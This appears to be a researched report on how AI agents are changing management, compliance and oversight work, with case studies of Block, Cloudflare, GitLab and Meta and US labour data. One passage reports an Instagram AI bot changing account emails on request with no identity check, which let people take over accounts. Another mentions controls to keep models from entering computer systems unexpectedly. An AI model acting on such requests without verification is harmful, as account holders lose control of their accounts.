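On December 3, 2026, the White House announced deadlines for commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety. The companies are also to announce a process for internal controls by that date, partly to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by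 January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then.

These commitments should create some oversight jobs at six AI developers, but they don't apply to a bank or an insurer that runs agents on those developers' models. They also aren't law. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding". The audits might save the bank some work, because it could rely on them instead of testing the model itself. It would still have to find out whether its own agent can reach accounts it shouldn't.

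### What earlier rules cost

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a useful precedent because it requires checking inside companies. Congress passed it in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Managers of listed companies must assess every year whether their controls over financial reporting work, and larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies after the first year of these assessments and found an average cost of about $4.4 million. Its survey for 2006 put the average at about $2.9 million. The two samples differ, but the drop suggests that much of the early cost was for one-time work, such as writing down controls for the first time.

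For compliance as a whole, the best estimate comes from Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023). They combined data on the jobs in individual workplaces with descriptions of each job's tasks to estimate how much of a firm's pay goes to work done to comply with government rules. Between 2002 and 2014, the average was 1.34% to 3.33% of the wage bill, depending on how broadly they counted compliance work. The total for 2014 was as much as $239 billion, or $289 billion with capital costs.

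The share grew slowly. A chart in NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation*, a summary of the research, shows the narrow measure rising from about 1.48% of wages in 2002 to 1.58% in 2014, and the broad one from about 3.54% to just under 3.84%. These levels are a little higher than the averages above, perhaps because the chart gives large firms more weight. Those years include the start of Sarbanes-Oxley and the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, but neither seems to have changed the average firm's staffing much. The average could hide a much larger effect on listed companies and banks, since most firms are neither.

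In the later journal version, Trebbi and Zhang find that compliance costs as a share of wages first rise with firm size and then fall. At firms with around 500 employees, the share is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms. If compliance were entirely a fixed cost, the share would fall steadily as firms grew. One likely reason for the initial rise is that many rules exempt small companies. Above about 500 employees, the fixed part of the cost seems to matter more, which gives the largest companies an advantage.

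Firms have also kept most compliance work in-house. The estimates exclude outside lawyers, accountants and consultants, but *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, a Cato Institute brief based on the research, cites industry surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing.

By these numbers, new rules could make up for only limited cuts in management. In the public firms that Gulati and colleagues studied, managers were 25.2% of employees. If they earned only the average wage, they would take about a quarter of the wage bill, and doubling a firm's compliance labor would use up the savings from cutting 5% to 13% of its managers. Since managers earn more than average, the actual percentages are lower. A company that halved its management would save much more than it spent on doubling its compliance staff. But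 the estimate covers only work that government rules create, so it leaves out the checks a company makes for its own reasons.

### The person who takes the blame

Companies keep some of those checks because they reduce liability after a mistake. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and each wrong decision costs the company $2,000 in compensation and fines. A reviewer costs $5 of staff time per decision and catches one error in ten. She prevents $2 of losses per decision, which doesn't cover her pay. But if courts and regulators treat her review as evidence of reasonable care and reduce the compensation and fines for the remaining errors by a fifth, she saves another $3.60. The total savings of $5.60 per decision exceed her pay, so the company keeps her.

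In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish studied well-known accidents involving automated systems, and the press coverage of them, and argued that people in this position can end up with the responsibility for events they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As EPIC, an organization for ethnographers in business, summarizes the idea, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

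Elish's cases were accidents, but her argument carries over easily to office decisions. A reviewer with 600 loan files to approve in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. When one of the loans turns out to be a mistake, the record shows that she approved it. Her employer generally still has to pay for the damage, so she suffers mostly criticism and harm to her career. If the investigation stops with her, the agent's faults may also go unfixed. In her summary on the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* page, Elish warns that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests human judgment can always override the machine, while control in practice is more complicated.

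A reviewer who expects the blame will also protect herself by sending some files to her manager. If she sends 5% of her 600 files and the manager spends 10 minutes on each, that takes five hours of the manager's day. So a reviewer can create a lot of coordination work even if she does little to improve decisions.

Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT, argues that companies should take people out of such positions. In a book excerpt in MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, Cheek writes that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that insist on a human in the loop for decisions "a machine could have made yesterday". The claim does not cover every decision, and Cheek argues for it there without giving data.

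Cheek seems right about the reviewer with 48 seconds per file, since she slows every decision and gives customers false comfort. But competition won't necessarily eliminate her job. As long as courts and regulators reward companies for having a reviewer, a rival that drops its own saves $5 per decision and loses $5.60 in errors and penalties. Better agents are more likely to eliminate the job. If the error rate halves, she saves only $2.80 per decision, less than the $5 she costs, so the company has no financial reason to keep her. Jobs that depend on liability therefore become harder to justify as agents improve, though slowly where a single error can cost millions. Jobs that a statute requires remain until lawmakers change it.

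### Which duties grow with the number of agents

Most of the legal duties grow with the number of purposes a company uses AI for, not with the number of agents it runs.

| Duty | What the work grows with | Whether a person must do it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning and training overseers (EU) | High-risk uses and how risky they are | Yes |
| Overruling or stopping a system (EU) | Cases the overseers question | Yes |
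| Confirming matches in remote identification (EU) | Matches the company acts on | Yes, two people for each |
| Keeping logs (EU) | Decisions | No, the system generates them |
| Telling workers and other people affected (EU) | Rollouts and people affected | Not specified |
| Reporting serious incidents (EU) | Incidents | Not specified |
| Safety team, outside auditor and board review (US, voluntary) | Developers taking part | Yes |

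Suppose a company has ten high-risk uses of AI and spends 400 hours a year on each for training, monitoring and paperwork. Serious incidents happen once in 10,000 decisions and take 10 hours each to report and fix. At 100,000 decisions a year, the legal work takes 4,100 hours. At a million decisions, it takes 5,000 hours, so the time per decision falls from about two and a half minutes to 18 seconds. If two people had to spend three minutes each confirming every decision, the confirmations alone would take 10,000 hours at the lower volume and 100,000 at the higher.

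Agents can also do part of the compliance work, because sending notices, filling in forms and collecting documents are close to the clerical tasks they already handle. The July regulation requires the EU's AI Office to prepare a questionnaire, with an automated tool, for deployers that must assess effects on fundamental rights. There is little evidence on how much labor agents save in compliance departments, and the wage estimates stop in 2014, long before agents could do this work.

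If 300 of the 400 hours per use in the example are paperwork and agents do 80% of it, each use still needs 160 hours of human work. At 100,000 decisions, the ten uses and their incidents then take 1,700 hours a year, roughly one full-time job instead of more than two. The Act would still require trained people with the authority to stop each system, but one person could hold that responsibility for several systems alongside other work. Counts of AI governance jobs are therefore a better guide to how much oversight work the law creates than the list of duties.

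## What companies have changed since deploying agents

In 2026, several technology companies cut staff and said that AI would take over much of the work of managing. The best-documented cases are Block, Cloudflare, GitLab and Meta. All four were growing when they made the cuts, so falling demand doesn't explain them. The companies have reported how many people left but have said very little about who or what now does their work, so it is harder to tell whether agents explain the cuts.

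### Block

On February 26, Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to about 6,000. According to Banking Dive, he told shareholders that a much smaller team using Block's own AI tools "can do more and do it better". Burleigh (2026) reports in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* that he reached the figure by working out the fewest people the company could run on. The figure doesn't show which work agents took over, because he based it on the staff Block needs rather than the tasks agents can do.

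Block has rehired very few of the people it laid off. Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026) reported that about four returned within weeks, and one of them said Block's leaders had blamed the layoff on a clerical error.

By August, Dorsey was saying that Block developed and shipped products faster than before and that other companies could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). The results partly support him. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* puts third-quarter gross profit at $3.24 billion, 22% more than a year earlier. Block had about 40% fewer employees, so gross profit per employee roughly doubled. But a payments company keeps earning fees on products that former staff built, so a few good quarters can't show whether the smaller staff can maintain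 and replace them.

In November, Block cut jobs again, in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. It hasn't disclosed how many. In February, Dorsey had argued for one large cut, saying that repeated rounds damage morale and trust. The November message to staff, which Business Insider reviewed, mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" and changes to some reporting lines, but did not specifically mention AI.

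Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or at least $200,000 for each job cut. It had recorded $495 million in restructuring charges by September, which the savings would cover in about seven months. Block would save this money whether agents do the departed managers' work, the remaining staff do it, or nobody does.

### Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, cut more than 1,100 jobs in May, about a fifth of its staff. In *Building for the future*, the email announcing the cut, Prince and Zatlyn told employees that the company's use of AI had grown by more than 600% in three months and that staff ran thousands of agent sessions a day. They said they were not cutting costs.

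Matthew Prince, the chief executive, gave a fuller explanation in *The Wall Street Journal* two weeks later. He divided employees into builders, sellers and "measurers", an idea borrowed from a 1954 book by the management writer Peter Drucker, and said that the vast majority of the people he had laid off were measurers. *Cloudflare posted record revenue, then cut 20% of its workforce* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he counted middle management, finance, legal, internal audit and revenue recognition (deciding when a sale counts as income) as measurers. Most of these are managers or control functions, so the layoffs targeted coordination work.

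According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO Prince says builders and sellers are safe*, Cloudflare thinned out middle management because, Prince says, AI lets each manager handle more direct reports without losing track of the team. It also merged its operations staff into one group that relies on AI for specialist knowledge, cut marketing heavily, and automated more of finance. Garicano's formula predicts wider spans when managers spend less time on each subordinate. But Cloudflare has not said how wide its spans were before or after, and its sevenfold rise in AI use could come mostly from engineers writing code.

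Some of the measurers' work has to continue because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires Cloudflare, as a listed company, to assess its financial controls every year. Agents may now collect the evidence for a smaller audit team to sign off on, or the outside auditor may do more of the testing and charge for it. A jump in audit fees would suggest that the outside auditor had taken on some of the work.

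BNP Paribas analysts used LinkedIn profiles to estimate that the number of engineers at Cloudflare rose from 1,308 to 1,894 in the weeks after its layoffs, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare cut 1,100 jobs and then grew its engineering team* (2026). Few companies can hire 586 engineers that fast, so part of the increase probably comes from people changing their job titles. An operations analyst who becomes an "engineer" on LinkedIn may still spend much of the week tracking other people's work.

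### GitLab

GitLab, which makes software for storing, reviewing and releasing code, announced its restructuring on May 11. In its letter to customers and investors, GitLab (2026) said it would remove up to three layers of management in some functions, leave many of the countries where it had only a few staff, and reorganize research and development into about 60 smaller teams, nearly twice as many as before. It also planned to have agents automate reviews, approvals and handoffs, which is the most specific list of coordination work that any of the four companies has published.

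GitLab's final cut covered about 14% of its employees, roughly 350 people, and 22 countries, according to The Next Web's *GitLab to cut 14% of staff and exit 22 countries*. Its revenue had grown 23%.

GitLab's chief executive, Bill Staples, told staff that eight layers were too many for a company of its size, and that each layer adds a place where messages get filtered. This is Williamson's old argument about control loss, which has nothing to do with AI. GitLab had about 2,500 employees. If the eight layers run from the chief executive to the front line and every manager had the same number of direct reports, that number was less than three. With five layers, it would be about seven. Managers handled seven direct reports long before AI agents existed, so GitLab could have removed layers without agents. Staples wrote that the restructuring was "not an AI optimization or cost cutting exercise".

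Doubling the number of teams may add coordination work. Thirty teams make 435 pairs, and sixty make 1,770. Unless the share of pairs that need to talk falls by about three quarters, people will spend more time coordinating between teams. GitLab's answer is to give each team a piece of work from beginning to end, which should help, though teams that share customers and a code base will still have to agree on some things.

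Staples also expects demand for software to grow as it gets cheaper to produce, and plans to reinvest most of the savings. GitLab is therefore trying to reduce the coordination each piece of work requires while doing much more work.

### Meta

Meta planned the most radical change of the four and then dropped much of it. In January, Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. Agents would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees while small groups of staff oversaw them, and many teams could shrink by 60%, according to a Reuters investigation that Orosz (2026) recounts in *The Pulse*. Meta planned layoffs for May and November. It laid off 10% of its employees on May 20 but called off planning for the November round.

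Accounts differ on why Meta retreated. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* says that the technology did not deliver, while Reuters also described employees in open revolt by May. Both were probably factors. *Zuckerberg ‘Admits’ Meta’s Layoffs Were Ineffective* (Marneedi, 2026) reports that in July Zuckerberg told staff agents had improved more slowly over the previous four months than executives expected, and that bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". Outlook Business reports that Meta calls Project OT a scenario-planning exercise and says it moved thousands of employees to new teams working on AI.

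Some teams at Meta shrank by 30% to 40%, and Orosz says they struggled with their workloads. Infrastructure and product teams also lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to labeling data for AI training. Some of those engineers knew things about Meta's systems that nobody else did, and an agent can use that knowledge only if someone has written it down.

Meta's experience is the strongest evidence that agents won't quickly replace managers and teams, because the company builds AI itself and its leaders badly wanted the plan to work. But that experience reflects the agents of early 2026. Models have improved a good deal since July, and a company that tried the same plan now might get further.

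### How common flattening is

Amazon started flattening its hierarchy before today's agents existed. Nolan (2025), in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart*, reported that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was raising the number of individual contributors per manager and removing layers, arguing that middle managers can slow the company down and weaken people's sense of ownership. AI was part of the background, but his reasons would justify the same change without it.

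Citigroup is an even weaker example. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) lists its restructuring with those at Meta, GitLab and the security company CrowdStrike as recent ones that fueled debate about AI and flatter organizations. This doesn't show that agents took over any of the bank's coordination work. Goldman also reports that Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, thinks the largest changes are still concentrated in companies with advanced technology.

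Surveys suggest that cutting management layers is common. In a survey of 15,000 professionals worldwide by the consultancy Korn Ferry, about 41% said their companies had done so in the previous year. Their answers don't show that AI replaced those layers. The figure is also a share of employees, not companies. If one company with 4,100 employees removes a layer and nine companies with 5,900 employees between them don't, 41% of employees will report a cut although only 10% of companies made one.

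In a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group, 38% expected fewer middle managers as companies adopt AI, and 36% expected fewer frontline managers and project leaders (Tilo, 2026, *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?*). Only 4% expected cuts among top executives. These answers reflect what leaders plan or fear, and Meta's case shows that plans made in January can be abandoned by May.

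In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit. A company that had replaced a whole layer of managers with agents would normally see the savings in its operating profit, so most companies have probably not made this change. Some may have made it but reported no gain because they spent the savings on new products or AI, as GitLab intends to do.

### Other reasons to cut

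Managers have an incentive to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice known as "AI-washing". In an interview that Angelo quotes, the investor Marc Andreessen said that every large company is overstaffed, many of them by 75%, and that they now have the "silver bullet excuse". Angelo also cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which by May had tied 49,135 U.S. layoffs in 2026 to AI, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Because such counts depend on the reasons employers give, AI-washing could inflate them.

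Block had been cutting jobs for two years before it attributed layoffs to AI. It employed 13,000 people in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that the company's growth had "far outpaced" that of its business. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Its stock lagged during this restructuring, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Days after Block announced the AI layoffs in February, Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described deep cynicism about the stated reason. The Decoder reports that Dorsey later admitted to overhiring during the pandemic.

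Cloudflare overhired after the pandemic boom, growing from 3,682 employees in late 2023 to 5,156 two years later. Cutting 1,100 jobs from that total would leave about 4,050 people, still 10% more than in late 2023. Overhiring could therefore explain the full size of Cloudflare's cut. It less easily explains Block's, which left the company with under half its 2023 staff.

The kinds of jobs Cloudflare cut are better evidence of its reasons than the number of jobs. A company that had hired too many people would probably cut across most departments, but Cloudflare mainly cut managers and control staff and kept recruiting engineers. This makes it more believable that Prince, its CEO, expects AI to do the work of the people it laid off. It doesn't show that AI is doing that work, because a company under pressure would also cut the people whose absence customers notice last.

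Investors push companies the same way, and higher interest rates make them less patient with losses. Cloudflare had an operating loss of $62 million in the first quarter, and its stock fell more than 15% after it reported the results. Cloudflare made cuts in May but kept losing money. In the third quarter, its revenue rose 39%, but its net loss widened to $34.1 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Cloudflare Q3 Loss Widens* (2026).

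AI can also lead to layoffs when companies cut jobs to pay for it, even if it does none of the work of the people laid off. Rogelberg (2026), in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*, cites a forecast of more than $730 billion in AI investment this year and quotes the finance chief of Synopsys, a chip-design software company, as saying that AI's cost "was pretty reasonable until it wasn't". The research firm Morningstar said that Cloudflare was trading salaries for infrastructure costs. Cloudflare's gross margin had fallen from 75.9% to 71.2%, or about $120 million a year on quarterly revenue of $639.8 million. If the average job cost $150,000 a year, cutting 1,100 jobs saved $165 million a year, and nearly three quarters of that would go to offsetting the lower margin.

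### What the companies have not measured

Neither Cloudflare's email nor GitLab's letter gives figures for hours spent in meetings, time spent waiting for approval, or the share of the week managers spend on reporting. Without such figures from before and after deployment, a smaller headcount is weak evidence of any change in coordination work.

Suppose Block's 10,000 employees spent a quarter of their time on coordination, equivalent to 2,500 full-time jobs. If the remaining 6,000 also spend a quarter of their time on it, that falls by 40% to 1,500 jobs. But time spent on all other work would fall by the same proportion, so agents would not have made the company leaner in the way Dorsey claims. If the remaining staff instead spend 42% of their time briefing agents, checking their output and covering for departed managers, the company does as much coordination as before. Its accounts would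 show the same payroll savings in both cases.

Counting meetings before and after the cuts wouldn't show whether agents reduced coordination work either. A company that loses 40% of its people loses 64% of the pairs who might need to talk to each other, so total meeting hours would fall sharply even without agents. A fair test would compare coordination hours per remaining employee with those at a similar company that shrank without deploying agents.

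Heather Zorn, a vice president at Amazon, told a *Fortune* conference that the company tracks AI adoption, then engagement, then results such as time saved, but that "the ultimate KPI is revenue growth". These measures don't show whether coordination work has grown or shrunk, because time saved on a task leaves out the time a colleague spends checking the result, and revenue can grow for many reasons.

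Executives' estimates suggest smaller effects than the cuts imply. Andy Williamson, the training executive, told Goldman that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, most of them to keep people in sync. If agents took over all of those meetings, and the rest of the manager's work grew in proportion to the number of subordinates, a span of 8 could widen to 12. Doubling the span would require agents to take over half of the manager's work.

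GitLab could run a better test than most companies because software like its own can record when someone asks for a review and when a colleague approves it. The company could publish how long its reviews and approvals took before the restructuring, how long they take now, and how many approvals still need a person. These figures would be better evidence of coordination overhead than the number of management layers.

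### Agents on the organization chart

A company that replaces some managers with agents has to decide who is responsible for the agents. Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial and operating officer, expects organization charts to list agents alongside teams. She told the *Fortune* conference in October that she had heard of a couple of companies doing so. She thinks agents, like employees, need context, information and goals that may change, and that employees will be responsible for training and deploying them.

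In July, Block released Buzz, a workspace in which agents join as members alongside employees and the system logs each agent's actions under its own identity, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). If an agent sends a merchant the wrong offer, staff can use the log to find out which agent did it, but not which person should have prevented the mistake.

Paul Cheek, the MIT lecturer who wants companies to remove human bottlenecks, proposes a different kind of org chart. *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026) says it would show which systems and budgets each employee or agent can use and whom to consult about each project. It would change as the company adds or retires agents, or as agents build other agents. Cheek has made a prototype, but by late September he hadn't found a company using such a chart.

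The Conference Board found that responsibility for AI-related decisions was inconsistent or unclear, and it advises companies to settle who makes those decisions and who is accountable for what AI produces. In 2025, the drug company Moderna put its human resources and technology departments under a single executive, partly because of its work with OpenAI. One person there can decide whether a job should go to an employee or an agent, while in most companies two departments would have to agree.

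Vague access rules can quickly cause harm. Orosz describes an Instagram failure that let anyone take over an account, including Barack Obama's, by asking an AI bot to change the account's email address. A company would normally require a new clerk to check who was asking before changing account details, but the bot could make the change without that check.

Spending limits are easier to set, and they largely determine how much work an agent creates for people. Suppose a purchasing agent places 1,000 orders a month, of which 200 are for more than $500 and 30 for more than $5,000. If a manager approves every order above the limit and spends 10 minutes on each, approvals take about 33 hours a month with a $500 limit and 5 hours with a $5,000 limit. The company can choose either limit, depending on how large a mistake it is willing to risk without human review.

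Companies that run many agents seem to have chosen loose supervision. Rob Levin, a senior partner at McKinsey, told Nolan that two or three people can manage the 50 to 100 agents that one client runs across its business. That is 17 to 50 agents per person, or 48 minutes to 2.4 hours per agent in a 40-hour week. If each agent finishes 40 tasks in that week, its manager has about one to four minutes per task. At that pace, managers can look into exceptions and read samples, but they can't check everything carefully. Nick South of Boston Consulting Group told Nolan that the layer of people who orchestrate agents "will need to be bigger than it is today", which would follow if companies decide that a few minutes per task isn't enough.

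Software suppliers hope to take over some of this coordination work. GitLab is building a service that assigns work to agents, passes on context, resolves conflicts, enforces policy and brings in a person when necessary, much as many middle managers do. It already charges customers for the work agents do on its platform, in addition to subscriptions. A customer that replaced managers with such a service would be paying a bill that grows with the amount of work its agents do, instead of salaries.

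## What has happened to managers' jobs and to new oversight roles

Block, Cloudflare and GitLab together cut about 5,500 jobs. Even if all of those people had been managers, they would make up less than 0.03% of managers in the United States, too few to show whether management as a whole is changing. In national data since 2022, advertisements for middle managers have fallen steeply, but the number of people working as managers has not.

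### More managers, fewer openings

The main official count of managers comes from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) monthly household survey. According to *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*, 21.2 million people worked in management occupations in the third quarter of 2026. That was 285,000 more than a year earlier, although total employment fell by almost 700,000. The first two rows below are annual averages from an earlier BLS table.

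| | People in management occupations | Share of all employed people | Other workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20.9 million | 13.0% | 6.7 |
| 2024 | 20.7 million | 12.8% | 6.8 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 20.9 million | 12.8% | 6.8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 21.2 million | 13.0% | 6.7 |

Changes this small could be sampling noise, and the BLS updates its population estimates every January, which can shift the totals, so it is safest to call the line flat. BLS figures go back further for a broader group that also includes accountants and human resources specialists. That group's share of employment was 18.5% in 2022 and 19.5% in October 2026.

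Employers report far fewer managers than households do. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 11.1 million management jobs in May 2025, or 7.2% of all jobs, from a survey of about 1.1 million workplaces. The household survey includes self-employed people, such as those who run their own restaurants, and relies on how people describe their own work. The employer survey uses payrolls and leaves out the self-employed, so its smaller number is the better one for large organizations.

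The employer data also show management growing. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, compared how fast occupations grew in 2015–19 and 2023–25 after removing the average growth of the industries that employ them. Operations specialties managers, who include finance, technology and human resources managers, outgrew the average job by 4.7% a year in the first period and 5.5% in the second. Supervisors of office staff outgrew it by 1.2% a year in the first period but lagged it by 2.4% in the second. Levanon attributes the supervisors' decline to having fewer clerks left to supervise.

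This differs from the route to less management that Dorsey and Botha describe. A billing supervisor loses her job because software does the billing, even if nobody has found a better way to supervise billing clerks. But the evidence for a clerical decline is weaker than Levanon suggests. The household survey counted 16.0 million office and administrative workers in 2023 and 16.2 million in the third quarter of 2026. His figures also pool three years of employer reports, so they include little data from 2025 and none from 2026, when companies began using agents heavily.

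FRED's *All Employees, Management of Companies and Enterprises* (2026), the official series closest to corporate headquarters employment, fell by about 10,000 jobs between December 2025 and April 2026, to 2.61 million. It counts everyone who works in a head office, including receptionists, so it can't show how many of the lost jobs were managers'.

U.S. job postings for middle managers in late 2025 were about 42% below their April 2022 level, according to Quartz, which cites the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. April 2022 was the peak of a hiring boom, so the fall looks larger than it would from an ordinary year. Still, a drop of that size seems hard to reconcile with a flat number of managers.

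Manager postings can fall while the number of managers rises, because most postings are to replace someone who left. Suppose a company has 1,000 managers. In a good year 150 leave and it creates 30 new positions, so it advertises 180 jobs. In a slow year 100 leave and it creates 5, so it advertises 105. Postings have fallen by 42% even though the company has more managers than before.

Learning News' *External job moves slow as hiring thresholds rise* describes a Revelio Labs analysis that found job switching among U.S. white-collar workers fell sharply after 2022. In EPI's *Economic Indicators JOLTS analysis* (2026), economist Elise Gould notes that the hiring rate in March was still far below its pre-pandemic level. Companies can also fill a post internally without advertising it, or drop the word "manager" from the title.

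Falling postings can also be a sign that headcount will soon fall. If the company in the example let 100 managers leave each year and replaced only 50, it would lose 5% of its managers annually. If that had happened nationwide since 2023, the household survey would now show about 3 million fewer managers, and it doesn't. A smaller decline, or one that started in 2026 at the largest companies, could still be hidden in the national total.

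### The missing white-collar jobs

In a November report, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, helped to found, estimate that the economy has about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 growth trend had continued. That trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs by now, compared with the actual total of about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

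Slightly under half of that gap is an actual decline. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 in the gap are jobs that would have been added if the old trend had continued. Irwin and Brown report that the researchers attribute the missing jobs to companies not hiring, rather than to layoffs.

These figures are consistent with the flat count of managers. The 31.9 million is about a fifth of U.S. employment, the same share as the industries that Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes as Levanon's "white-collar core". If the report uses that group, it counts a bank's receptionists and leaves out a hospital's managers. A company can also cut back on hiring and keep all its managers. If it has 1,000 employees, 250 of them managers, and doesn't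 replace 50 juniors who leave, its managerial intensity rises from 25% to 26.3%.

Those core industries kept growing in output over the three years. The cuts started well before agents could do much office work, although good agents would also let companies do more with fewer people. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The estimated number of missing jobs also depends on the trend line. If white-collar hiring was unsustainably fast in the 2010s, the line should be flatter and fewer jobs are missing.

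Entry-level job postings are slightly better evidence of AI's effect, because they differ between industries. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, the share barely changed. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing some junior work, though the difference is small.

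The shortage isn't limited to juniors. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that senior-level postings rose 13.5% between January 2025 and May 2026, while mid-level postings fell 6.7% and entry-level postings fell 6.3%. A senior job doesn't necessarily involve managing anyone. In software development, 69.3% of postings in early 2026 were senior, and most of those jobs presumably involve writing code or directing agents that write it.

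### Which coordination skills employers ask for less

Job postings list the skills employers want, which gives some indication of what managers do that headcounts can't. *Skill Deprioritization*, a paper in *Management Science*, uses job advertisements to find out which parts of coordination work employers expected AI to take over. The researchers collected more than 11 million postings by 1,820 listed U.S. companies from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and sorted 657 skills into ten kinds of organizing work. They then compared companies in industries where language models could do much of the work with companies in industries where the models could do less.

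The middle column below shows how much the number of postings asking for each skill changed at the more exposed companies, relative to the others. The last column shows the range of changes consistent with the data, calculated from the published margins of error.

| Skill | Change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring performance | −23% | −34% to −11% |
| Dividing work into tasks | −23% | −32% to −12% |
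| Written communication | −21% | −33% to −8% |
| Coordinating between people and teams | −21% | −33% to −7% |
| Solving unexpected operational problems | −19% | −30% to −6% |
| Live communication, such as meetings | −18% | −31% to −3% |
| Resolving conflicts | −20% | −38% to +3% |
| Designing incentives | −14% | −30% to +6% |
| Assigning people and resources to tasks | −9% | −23% to +7% |
| Staffing | +18% | −37% to +118% |

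The researchers conclude that task allocation and conflict resolution were more stable, which suggests that these depend more on human judgment. The conclusion seems fair for assigning people and resources but is weak for conflict resolution. The best estimate for conflict resolution is a 20% fall, about as large as the fall for coordination. It misses statistical significance only because fewer postings mention conflict and the estimate is less precise. The fall became significant when the researchers used another way to decide which industries were exposed. The staffing estimate is almost uninformative, since its range runs from a large fall to more than a doubling, and the two groups of companies were already diverging on staffing before ChatGPT.

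Some of the declines are part of a general fall in hiring at the exposed companies. The falls in coordination and task division held up when the researchers adjusted for the total number of jobs each company advertised. The fall in task division is the best-supported result because, unlike the fall in coordination, it was also among the most robust in two further tests of the method. Companies in exposed industries also advertised fewer managerial jobs relative to other jobs, which is consistent with each manager supervising more people.

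Postings asking for task-division skills fell suspiciously early, by about 23% in the first three months after ChatGPT came out, when few companies could have reorganized. The researchers think managers were acting on what they expected AI to do. Exposed industries such as software and finance may instead have been cutting back because interest rates had risen. To guard against this, the researchers dropped technology and professional-services companies, matched similar firms and tested false launch dates, and the main results mostly held. The data end in November 2023, so they show early expectations about chatbots and nothing about agents.

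More recent job postings seem to show the opposite. Revelio Labs' *AI is increasing the value of leadership* (2026) reports that over 36% of U.S. postings now ask for leadership skills, a share that has risen since early 2025. The share rose most for middle-management jobs, by 3.2 percentage points in a year, and rose more in occupations more exposed to AI. Revelio Labs takes this as a sign that companies need more coordination and oversight as they adopt AI.

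But job postings that mention leadership also fell, by 8% over the year. Other postings fell by 20%, so the share that mention leadership rose. That share would also rise if companies stopped hiring juniors and wanted no more leadership than before.

The pay figures are even harder to interpret. Postings that mention leadership now offer about 40% more than others at the same seniority, but the difference was around zero until mid-2023. A change in the mix of jobs is a more likely explanation than leadership becoming that much scarcer in under three years, since the comparison adjusts for seniority but doesn't appear to adjust for occupation.

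The two findings can both be true. An employer might delete "prepares weekly status reports" and "monitors team performance" from a job advertisement and add "leads a team through change". The manager would then do less routine coordination and more coordination that takes judgment, as the theory of the coordination floor implies.

### How many people oversee AI

Three kinds of new job come up most often in discussions of AI oversight. An AI governance officer writes the rules for using AI, keeps a list of the systems in use and decides which ones need approval. An agent supervisor gives agents their goals, handles the cases they can't and answers for the results. An AI auditor tests whether the rules and controls work and should be independent of the people who run the systems.

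No official data series counts the new oversight jobs, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into about 830 occupations under a 2018 classification that has no category for them. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* describes the same problem with jobs from new technologies generally. A company that appoints an AI auditor will probably report the job as an accountant, compliance officer or security analyst. Counting job titles in advertisements wouldn't solve the problem, because "AI governance" can describe a full-time job or just one of a lawyer's duties.

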